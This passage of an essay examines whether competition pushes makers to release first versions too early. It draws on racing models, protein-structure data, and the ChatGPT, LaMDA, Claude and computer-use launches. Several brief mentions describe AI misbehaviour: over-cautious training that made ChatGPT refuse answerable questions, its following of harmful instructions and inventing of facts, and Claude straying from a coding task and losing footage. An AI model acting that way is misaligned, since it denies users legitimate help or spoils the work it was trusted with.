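Without rivals, the maker stops when further work would improve quality by only 10% a year, but when *h* is 0.9, it stops while quality is still growing at 100% a year. Waiting the full 2.4 years would leave the maker only a 12% chance of finishing first and cut its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.08.

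Unlike in the illustration, the runner-up in a real race usually gets something. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model scientific races in which the runner-up gets some credit. Two scientists may be working on the same problem, but neither knows whether the other has started, or when. In their model, each should stop when the rate of improvement equals the discount rate plus an extra term for the risk that the other finishes first. The extra term is larger when a rival is more likely, when the two probably started close together, and when the winner gets much more credit than the runner-up.

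Quality at release is much higher when the runner-up also gets credit. Suppose a rival is certainly in the race and started at most a year before or after. If the winner gets all the credit, the extra term is 1, and with the same *k* and *r* as before, quality at release is 0.48. If the runner-up gets half as much credit as the winner, the term drops to a third and quality rises to 0.70.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists invest more in projects that promise more acclaim, so the most important projects attract the most rivals. Those projects should therefore be the most hurried and the worst done.

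### Earlier theories of racing

The economist Yoram Barzel argued in 1968 that competition can bring innovations too early. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* illustrates the argument with farmland. A farmer in the East earns 200 a year. An unclaimed plot in the West would yield 200 in a certain year, 10 more in each later year and 10 less in each earlier one. It would be best for everyone if somebody moved west in that year, when the two farms yield the same. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, a farmer will move a year sooner and accept 190 to own it afterwards, and another will move a year before that.

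At a discount rate of 10%, somebody claims the plot ten years too early. Valued in the year when the farms are equal, the winner's ten years of losses and later gains both come to 1,100, so the race has used up the whole benefit of the new land. But *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (Duffy, 2004) argues that patent races limit the winner's monopoly profits and leave more of the benefit to consumers.

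Barzel's racers start doing something that is already possible but not yet worth doing, which is close to what Korzekwa says about first versions. But they have to see the prize in advance. Nobody raced to build the running machine, and Haddock points out that nobody in the 1700s could have assigned rights to the radio spectrum, because nobody had imagined it.

*Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) added quality to the theory. In its model, a firm makes a breakthrough in secret, and the invention gains value at a slowing rate until the firm patents it. Fear of preemption pushes firms to patent too early, while other forces push them to wait too long. For example, a firm ignores the money its rivals are still spending on the same research, and it may not care about helping later inventors build on its work.

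Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. In their simulation, the best research time was 43% longer than the time firms spent, and the seeds firms patented had only 62% of the possible value. Nobody could observe how a seed's value grew with research, so Hopenhayn and Squintani chose growth rates that roughly reproduced the industry's research times and profits. They also said that there were no systematic studies of how much fear of preemption matters.

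*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a race between researchers who make private breakthroughs and choose how long to let them mature. It finds that making researchers better at discovering ideas and making them better at developing ideas have contrasting effects on quality. The illustration above suggests that this is because faster discovery makes rivals turn up sooner, which raises *h* and lowers quality, while faster development raises *k* and improves quality.

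Rivalry can also make firms wait longer. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two firms that could each start research towards the same patent, whose value changes unpredictably. If one firm starts, the other may follow at once, and both then bear the expense of a patent race. Because each firm foresees this, it may wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Under other conditions, one firm starts well before the other.

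This is a problem for the timing claim. Several firms could have the knowledge and money to build something, and all of them could wait because none wants to start the race. But the firms in Weeds's model are deciding when to begin research, so we can infer little from the result about how polished their products will be.

### How Hill and Stein measured rivalry and quality

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. To find the shape, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error, and fires X-rays at them. The atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of spots. The scientist then builds a model of the protein and keeps adjusting it until it fits the pattern well enough. The scientist can cut corners by settling for poor crystals or by stopping the adjustments early.

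Scientists deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by the end of Hill and Stein's study period. Most journals and funders have required them to do so since the late 1990s. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before, so their data include only first versions.

They combined three measures of quality into one index:

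- Resolution is the finest spacing that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Below 1.5, individual atoms are distinguishable, and above 4, their positions are meaningless.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits data that the scientist set aside before building it. A perfect model scores zero and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means a mistake.

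The archive calculates or checks these numbers itself, so scientists cannot make their own work look better than it is. The numbers also measure only how well the scientists determined the structure, not how interesting the protein is.

Hill and Stein needed a separate measure of each protein's potential, meaning how important it looked before scientists started work on its structure. They used only what was known at that point, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly a paper on the structure would rank for citations in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

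A protein counts as part of a race if a second team deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the archive released the winning team's structure. Hill and Stein measured haste by the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This period excludes the months or years spent growing crystals but includes the time spent writing the paper.

### What they found

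Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising proteins were in races, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the promising ones. Scientists finished the structures of promising proteins more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

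One objection is that important proteins may be harder to solve. The table shows how the gap between promising and unpromising proteins changes with different comparisons, calculated from Hill and Stein's published coefficients.

| Comparison | Time saved on promising proteins | Quality lost, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All university and company laboratories | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Adjusting for the protein's size | 2.3 months | 0.61 |
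| Among structures by the same lead scientist | 1.5 months (not statistically significant) | 0.49 |
| Beyond the gap among publicly funded groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

Large proteins are harder to solve well, but they are not much more likely to be important, so adjusting for size barely changes the gap in quality. Careless scientists might be drawn to famous proteins, but that can explain only part of the gap, since the same lead scientist tends to do worse work on more promising proteins.

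The most convincing comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments have paid since the early 2000s to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and put the results in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to fear that someone would publish first. On the least promising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory produced structures of similar quality. The more promising the protein, the further the other laboratories fell behind, as we would expect if rivalry lowered quality.

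The groups' own work was also worse on promising proteins, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein subtract this difference, assuming it reflects some hidden difficulty that affects everyone. That leaves about 0.4 standard deviations as the effect of competition. If the groups felt some rivalry too, the subtraction removes part of the real effect, so Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate. But it could be too high if hidden difficulties affected ordinary laboratories more, since they tended to work on larger proteins.

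The groups were also much faster, averaging about seven months from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with 20 months for other laboratories. This was mostly because they seldom wrote papers. Faster work does not have to be worse, at least when the time saved does not come from work on the structure itself.

### Actual races and feared races

Structures in recorded races reached the archive about five months sooner than others but were almost the same quality, which doesn't fit this account well. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, since quality depends on how likely a scientist thinks a rival is, and a recorded race is a poor guide to that. Hughes, for example, hurried to announce the first laser because of a false rumour about Columbia.

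To get around the problem, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are more useful for medicine, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures also took about two months less and were about 0.2 standard deviations worse in quality. This is evidence about competition only if the human structures had no other reason to be worse. Hill and Stein could rule out size, since the human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler.

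Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have hidden the effect on speed about as much as the effect on quality. Perhaps two teams are more likely to finish close together when a protein is easy. Races would then involve easier proteins, which would hide some of the damage to quality.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that assigned the amount of competition at random. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists, and 309 completed the survey. Some read about a project they could expect to publish in a leading journal, and others about one for a less prestigious journal. On average, the first group put the chance of a rival at 72%, and the second at 57%. Both figures are far higher than the share of proteins in recorded races, which supports the idea that scientists worry about many rivals who never show up in the data.

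For another question, respondents were told that the chance of a rival was either below 10% or above 90%. When a rival was likely, they said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. But their score for taking precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, fell by a surprisingly small 3.4%. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the more substantial precautions.

So the scientists expected to spend a third less time while being almost as careful. They may have been reluctant to admit to sloppy work, even anonymously. They may also have meant that they would put other projects aside and work harder on this one, a possibility the illustration leaves out because it assumes quality depends only on time.

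The researchers then surveyed scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 complete responses in all from nearly 100,000 invitations. In every field, respondents said they would finish sooner if they had a likely rival, and in almost every field they said they would also do fewer checks. Structural biologists associated important projects with competition unusually strongly, so the link between importance and poor quality is probably weaker in other fields.

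### How bad the structures were, and who fixed them

Most of these first structures were still useful, since a rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. One published rule of thumb is a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed the resolution threshold, and 45% missed the R-free threshold. Drugs were also less likely to target proteins whose best available structure fell short.

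The study is good evidence that rivalry makes first versions worse. It is much weaker evidence that first versions are barely good enough, because the median structure had a resolution of 2.2 ångströms, which is good enough for drug design.

Later work recovered much of the lost quality. When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure with the best version anyone later deposited, the gap between the hurried work and their estimate of unhurried work shrank by about three-quarters. Among structures that were improved, the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and the best version took 4.1.

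Improving a rushed structure took a lot of work because the second team usually had to start again. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months at 3.0. Another scientist then has to grow new crystals and spend a full year to reach 2.5, so the two spend a year and a half on a one-year job. Hill and Stein contrast this with Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of 350 species, another ornithologist could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

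At $120,000 a structure, they estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on redoing hurried work. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The lower figures seem more believable, because the highest count all 54,816 repeated structures, whether or not they were any better. The lowest count only the 18,963 with the clearest improvements, and even some of those would presumably have been redone without a race, as equipment and methods got better.

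Structural biologists once had a way to avoid this waste. In the field's early days, a scientist who had crystallised a protein would announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. This made sense because growing the crystal was the uncertain part, and once one team had succeeded, a second team added little except pressure to hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals, including *eLife*, now promise not to penalise a paper because a rival published first, which should reduce haste because scientists lose less by finishing second.

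### When repair is cheap

A software company can fix a fault once and send the correction to every customer at almost no extra cost. A fix that costs $1 million to write costs ten cents a user if ten million people use the program. A carmaker has to pay to repair each car that has a faulty part.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled how the ability to fix software after release affects release dates. A fix costs about the same however many people use the program, so a software company has a reason to release it early with more bugs and fix them later, when it has more users. At comparable costs, a software monopolist in the model releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterwards.

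The software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers can benefit from having a flawed program sooner. Arora and colleagues also considered two competing firms in a 2003 version of the paper. The firm that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and makes up for them by spending more on fixes.

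Being able to repair a product after release can make the best release date much earlier, even without rivals. In the illustration at the start of this section, quality stops rising at release. Suppose instead that quality keeps rising just as fast afterwards, and that users pay each year for the quality they have. Waiting then gains nothing, and the best *m* is zero. More realistically, suppose that each year of use also costs 0.2 in support and harm from faults. The best time to release is then when quality first reaches 0.2, after about 12 weeks, compared with 2.4 years when repair was impossible.

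A first version with a quality of 0.2 is barely worth having, so this produces the pattern Korzekwa describes even when no company fears preemption. A rival could make the release even earlier. Like Barzel's farmers, a company might accept a period in which its product does more harm than good so that it can own the market later.

This reasoning depends on users coming back for the improved version. If a bad first impression drives them away for good, or if a fault can kill someone, the maker has a strong reason to wait even when the repair is cheap.

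### From scientific papers to products

Hill and Stein name several conditions that another field would have to meet to show the same results. People must agree beforehand on which projects are valuable, coming second must carry a significant penalty, and quality must come more from steady work than from lucky breakthroughs. Companies often meet the first condition, since several of them usually know that a better battery or a cheaper drug would sell.

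Products differ from papers most in the rewards for coming second. A company can sell a better version of a rival's product, but a scientist can't do much with a discovery that somebody else has already published. Few of the first sellers Golder and Tellis studied kept their lead. If firms understood this, they would have less reason to hurry than scientists do. But many may overrate the rewards of being first, and the reward a firm expects determines when it releases.

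Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, showed that competition between two firms can produce a poor first product even when neither fears preemption. In their model, both firms can use the same new technology, which keeps improving, and each can release one product. If buyers all want much the same quality, the firms race to release first, which reduces the first firm's profit. If buyers differ enough, one firm releases a low-quality product early and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing the technology, releases a better product and earns more in the end. In one example, the first firm also wanted to release earlier, and so at a lower quality, when buyers differed more.

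This fits Sood and Tellis's finding that many technologies perform worse than the incumbent when they enter the market and sell to a minority who value some other advantage. It also means that a bad first product followed by a good one from another company is weak evidence of a race, because the first company may have released when it wanted to.

Dutta and colleagues allow each firm only one release, which suits a drug or an aircraft better than a program. A software company can sell a poor version now and replace it later, making it both the early firm and the late one. Rivalry and cheap repair both favour an early release in this case, as they do for competing makers of chatbots. An aircraft maker with a rival also has a reason to hurry, but the cost of fixing aircraft already in service gives it a reason to get the design right before selling any.

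## Why OpenAI released a chatbot in 2022 and Google did not

By the autumn of 2022, at least three companies had chatbots that could talk about almost anything. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November. Google and Anthropic, a small company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, did not release theirs until the following March. All three chatbots ran on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Since the companies had similar technology, their decisions probably differed more because of incentives than because of what was feasible.

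### What Google had built

Google introduced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and described it as the most advanced ever, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). The World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023) reports that Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explained how the new chatbot worked. It generated several replies to each message, discarded any that it scored as unsafe, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they seemed, with sensibleness counting three times as much as either of the others. LaMDA could then check facts with a search tool and rewrite its answer. In one conversation, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was already active in 1918, more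 than fifty years before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a mention of her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

Raters found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, but known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. On both safety and factual support, LaMDA was still far behind workers Google paid to answer similar messages using a search tool. These results are useful evidence about Google's motives because its researchers published them ten months before ChatGPT came out, when nobody had yet accused the company of missing its chance.

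Some of the people who built LaMDA thought Google was too cautious. Mogg reports that two of them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left the company in 2021, apparently discouraged by its reluctance to take risks with their work.

### A public test about dogs

Google let outsiders try LaMDA before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022 it invited the public to sign up for an app called AI Test Kitchen (Washington Examiner, *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*, 2022). In the app's three demonstrations, LaMDA described an imaginary visit to a place the user named, broke a goal into smaller tasks, and held an open-ended conversation restricted to the topic of dogs.

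When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) warned that LaMDA could still produce toxic replies and stereotypes, although filters had reduced the risk.

People outside Google could use LaMDA in the test three months before ChatGPT came out, so the test was technically a release. But they couldn't ask it to debug a program or draft a letter. Google held back a chatbot that would talk about anything until it released Bard to the public in 2023.

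The test also shows that Google wanted to learn from users. People could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google called outside feedback the most helpful next step for improving LaMDA. Google disagreed with OpenAI about how many people should have access to a chatbot and how freely they should be able to use it.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic finished training its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had only about fifty employees and could have won fame and fortune by releasing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, chose to continue internal safety testing instead.

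In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said he had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. After ChatGPT started one anyway, Anthropic felt free to release Claude, and did so in March 2023. He thinks the delay probably gave the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market.

Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, since Anthropic presents itself as the cautious AI company. Outsiders also can't check how well the 2022 version worked. But he had told Perrigo much the same two years earlier, when he was less sure and said the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

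### How OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT

OpenAI had a working version of ChatGPT for some time before releasing it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces the project to early 2022, when a team was looking for ways to make GPT-3, the company's earlier language model, do what users wanted. The team thought a chatbot would help, because people's replies would show whether it had done a good job. But early testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for particular professions, and found that it lacked the right data.

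*Forbes* reported that OpenAI's leaders had decided that autumn to shelve the general chatbot (quoted in Willison, 2025). They changed their minds in November, after the specialist versions had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI a popular subject. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He told Kahn that releasing it was almost a last, desperate attempt.

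Rumours of a rival launch may also have hurried the decision. Some observers suspect that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude, or had even seen it demonstrated, though this is speculation. If so, Anthropic may have helped to start the race by building Claude, even though it did not release it. Hughes similarly announced the first laser early because of a rumour about Columbia. Kahn adds that OpenAI was raising money at the time, but the company called the timing a coincidence.

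ChatGPT was built on existing technology. Its underlying model had finished training in early 2022, and Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff saw the chatbot as a more polished version of something two years old. During part of the delay in 2022, OpenAI worked on products it then abandoned, so not all of that time went into improving ChatGPT.

### The launch and the known faults

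OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "research preview" and let people use it for free. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed ChatGPT's known faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. It might say it did not know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It was wordy, it guessed what people meant when it should have asked, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions.

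In a post on 11 December, quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed in "shipping early & often" and that nobody should yet rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

OpenAI underestimated demand. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it reached 100 million users in January.

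Given these numbers, it is hard to say that ChatGPT had the very low practical value that Korzekwa ascribes to most first versions. But many people were only playing with it, so the numbers don't prove that it was very useful. Kahn's examples from the first 24 hours include a software executive who got it to debug his code, a food blogger who got a cookie recipe, and many students who got their homework done. He judged its writing often good enough for a high school class but rarely as polished as an expert's. ChatGPT wrote quickly and fluently, but it was often wrong. It could not cite its sources, which LaMDA could already do in the laboratory, and it knew almost nothing about events after 2021.

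### Google's reasons for waiting

Google's employees soon asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. At a staff meeting in December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean answered that Google had to move carefully because of the "reputational risk" (The Independent, *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, 2022). Dean said Google was acting "more conservatively than a small startup" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). Gizmodo explained that Google worried a chatbot's mistakes might make people trust its other products less.

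Google had much more to lose than OpenAI. By Kahn's figures, OpenAI expected just under $30 million of revenue in 2022, while search brought Google $120 billion in the first nine months of that year. A chatbot that was wrong a tenth of the time might still delight people who had come to try an experiment, but a search engine with the same error rate would lose its users' trust.

Google had other reasons to hesitate. Search Engine Land, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that executives worried about chatbots answering without naming sources and about angering publishers who relied on Google for readers.

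According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai said in October 2025 that Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. In April 2026 he said that the internal version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google may have had a higher bar for quality, according to PPC Land.

The chief executive was recalling why a competitor beat him, and high standards are a flattering explanation. His account of the toxicity problem is believable because Google publicly admitted the problem before ChatGPT appeared. His claim that a launch was only months away is more doubtful. Google opened its chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT hardly changed the schedule, which is hard to reconcile with what reporters described at the time.

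### Google's alarm and the release of Bard

Several outlets, including Fortune (2023), reported that ChatGPT set off a "code red" inside Google. Gizmodo reported that Pichai moved employees to AI projects and that the company began testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

On 6 February 2023 Pichai introduced it as Bard. In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, he said that selected testers would get it first and the public within weeks. He suggested using it to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. But in a promotional demonstration, Bard got a fact about the telescope wrong. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 9%, according to Newman's *"Intense" Google All-Hands Meeting*.

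Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reports that one employee called the demonstration demoralising and another thought the effort looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard had not launched yet and was not meant to be a search engine, but conceded that Google could not stop people from using it as one.

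Google began opening Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. Thousands of people had tested it by then, but Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023).

The fall in Alphabet's shares supports what Pichai and Dean had said in December. Microsoft agreed in January to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI, even though ChatGPT often made mistakes. When Bard made one prominent mistake in February, before the public could use it, investors sold Alphabet's shares at once. They may have been reacting to more than the mistake, though, since Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, that same month.

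Google does not seem to have waited until its chatbot met the old standard. It launched Bard with a much smaller version of LaMDA, which was cheaper to run for large numbers of people. Thoppilan and colleagues had found that smaller versions gave worse answers and made more unsupported claims. Google may have made up for this with another year of work, but it more likely lowered its standard. Pichai said in 2025 that he had been excited by ChatGPT's launch because "the window had shifted". People would be more willing to forgive Google for releasing a chatbot that made things up once millions of them were happily using one.

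### What OpenAI learned from its users

OpenAI follows a policy it calls *iterative deployment*, in which it releases a system early, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The company says lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, shaped ChatGPT's safety measures.

The main change was in training. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly.

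OpenAI illustrated the result with a trick question about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a closely related model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose this single example itself, and trainers could have ranked answers without a public release. Still, OpenAI might not have known what to train for without seeing people struggle with GPT-3.

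Most importantly, ChatGPT showed OpenAI that people wanted a general chatbot. The company had spent months failing to work out what one was for, and the public found dozens of uses in a day. Newspapers in 1948 had similar trouble seeing what the transistor was for. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, later said that the staff worked on these models so much that they forgot how surprising they were to others. More internal testing would probably not have helped, because the testers were also too used to the models.

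A public release also produces far more data than a laboratory can. Thoppilan and colleagues collected 8,000 conversations to train LaMDA to be safe. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and if each had only one conversation, OpenAI would have had 125 times as many. But Google's workers had labelled every reply in the LaMDA conversations, whereas most users leave without labelling any. OpenAI asked people to report bad answers and mistakes by its content filter, and held a contest for the most useful feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in credit.

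Feedback works best on faults that the makers don't know about. OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT's answers included invented facts, and explained why this was hard to fix. During the later stage of training, OpenAI had no reliable source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Trainers also wrote example answers from their own knowledge, which did not always match what the model had learned. More complaints about invented facts would not have solved any of these problems. Feedback can also cause faults. ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers had preferred longer answers, which looked more thorough.

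There is also reason to doubt that OpenAI planned the launch mainly as a safety exercise. According to the account Willison quoted in 2023, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Critics reply that the company gets the benefits of an early release while the public suffers from the errors. On ChatGPT's first day, a user got it to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass, in the style of non-fiction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, compared ChatGPT to Galactica, a Meta model that had drawn similar complaints earlier that month (VentureBeat reported both).

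Users had at least chosen to try ChatGPT, and OpenAI had warned them. But warnings do little for people who ignore them, and Krawczyk said users would treat Bard as a search engine whatever Google told them. Warnings do nothing for people who never agreed to take part, such as a teacher who has to mark homework that a chatbot wrote. If Amodei was right to fear a race, the one that followed harms everybody, including people who never agreed to it, and OpenAI had little financial reason to take that harm into account.

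OpenAI says it releases weaker systems early to learn from their mistakes before it releases more capable ones. This is a good argument if early mistakes do little harm, if more capable systems fail in similar ways so that the lessons still apply, and if early release doesn't bring those systems forward and leave less time to prepare. In its announcement, OpenAI did not estimate the harm from early mistakes, and its evidence that lessons carry over was mostly its own account of GPT-3 and Codex.

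### What each company stood to lose

| Company | Had a working chatbot by | Opened it to the public | Delay | Main risk of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months | Losing trust in its search engine |
| Anthropic | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months | Starting a race |
| OpenAI | Sometime in 2022 | November 2022 | Less than a year | Embarrassment, with little revenue at stake |

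The timing claim does not hold for Google, which had the knowledge, the money and a working chatbot for almost two years, or about three if Meena counts. It fits OpenAI only loosely. OpenAI released ChatGPT within a year of starting work on it, but had first put it aside to work on other products.

The evidence supports the claim about quality more strongly. OpenAI and Google released ChatGPT and Bard with serious faults that they knew about and had warned people to expect. But customers had been using OpenAI's cruder GPT-3 since 2020, so if the technology in question is the language model rather than the chatbot, the public had already seen a worse version.

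Reputation explains the contrast between Google and OpenAI well, but not why Anthropic held back. Anthropic was even smaller than OpenAI and had no established product to damage, so it should have been the keenest to release. By Amodei's account, it held back because a race might harm other people. To cover this case, the explanation has to include any harm that a company's leaders care about. That makes it harder to refute, because almost any delay can be attributed to concern about some harm. AI companies had a different mix of reasons when they withheld models in 2026.

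Google's change of course is better evidence, because it lets us compare the company with itself. Between December 2022 and March 2023 its technology can't have improved much, and it still had a search business to protect. But a rival had appeared, which made waiting riskier, and in the release-timing model that is enough to make a company settle for lower quality. People had also become used to chatbots that made mistakes, so a flawed release was easier to excuse.

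## AI that operates a computer, from 2024 to 2026

In computer use, an AI model operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. How well this worked at release is easier to measure than how good ChatGPT was when it came out, because people used ChatGPT for so many different things. Researchers published a test of computer use in April 2024, six months before Anthropic released the capability to outside developers, and AI companies have reported scores on versions of that test ever since.

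### How a model uses a computer

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains the method. A user gives the model, Claude, an instruction, such as filling in a form with data from a spreadsheet. Claude receives a screenshot, decides what to do next and, if it needs to click, counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move. If a "Save" button is 840 pixels from the left of the screen and 410 from the top, Claude has to produce numbers close to those. If it is off by 50 pixels, it might click "Delete" instead. Software then carries out the click or keystroke and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until Claude determines that the task is finished.

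Developers had previously built special tools for models to use. A model that works from screenshots can in principle use any program a person can. But it receives a series of still images, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software.

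### The OSWorld test

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 369 tasks on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and another is to fill the background of an image with green. When the model stops, a script checks whether the files and settings are as they should be, regardless of how the model got there.

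The median task needs six actions, such as clicks, and took people two minutes, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to say so. In the original study, college students completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%.

### The October 2024 release

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use as a public beta, an unfinished version for people to try. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, and the next-best screenshot-only system scored 7.7%. Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Claude scored 22.0% when allowed more steps.

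Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was slow, often made mistakes, and had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. While employees were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks and, according to the MIT AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, to run Claude on a virtual machine rather than on their own computers.

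With a success rate of 14.9% on two-minute tasks, Claude would probably slow down everyday work. If a task takes two minutes to do by hand and half a minute to check, someone who hands it to Claude always has to check the result, and then has to do the task anyway if Claude failed. That takes an average of 0.5 + 0.851 × 2, or about 2.2 minutes. Claude would save time only if it succeeded more than 25% of the time, a rate it did not reach even with extra steps.

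Computer use fits the quality claim better than the telegraph cable, the laser or penicillin, because outsiders were given a version that worked badly. Some still found it worth exploring. For example, Replit, which makes tools for building software, was using it to test apps while its own AI agent built them.

It is less clear how promptly Anthropic released Claude's ability to operate a computer. Other systems had been doing this badly since at least April. But Claude still couldn't drag a file across the screen when the ability was released, so the company can't have spent long polishing it.

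The faults also fit Korzekwa's idea that makers reach a milestone by dropping practical requirements. A model that works from still pictures is easier to build than one that works from continuous video, and a model can do many office tasks without dragging anything.

### Why Anthropic released it so early

Anthropic gave two reasons. One was to get feedback from developers, much as OpenAI had sought it from ChatGPT's users.

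Computer use improved quickly after the release, but there is little evidence that feedback caused this. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the test, attributes the success of the leading models mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. The group also found that models with better general reasoning did better even without special training in computer use. A company can collect recordings and improve reasoning without releasing anything, though companies may have learned what to record from public use.

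The other reason was safety. Anthropic argued that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the danger depends on how capable the model is. Under the company's safety policy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need the stricter protections reserved for models that could contribute to catastrophes, but later models probably would. If those models were going to use computers anyway, Anthropic thought it better to encounter the problems first in a model that could do little harm.

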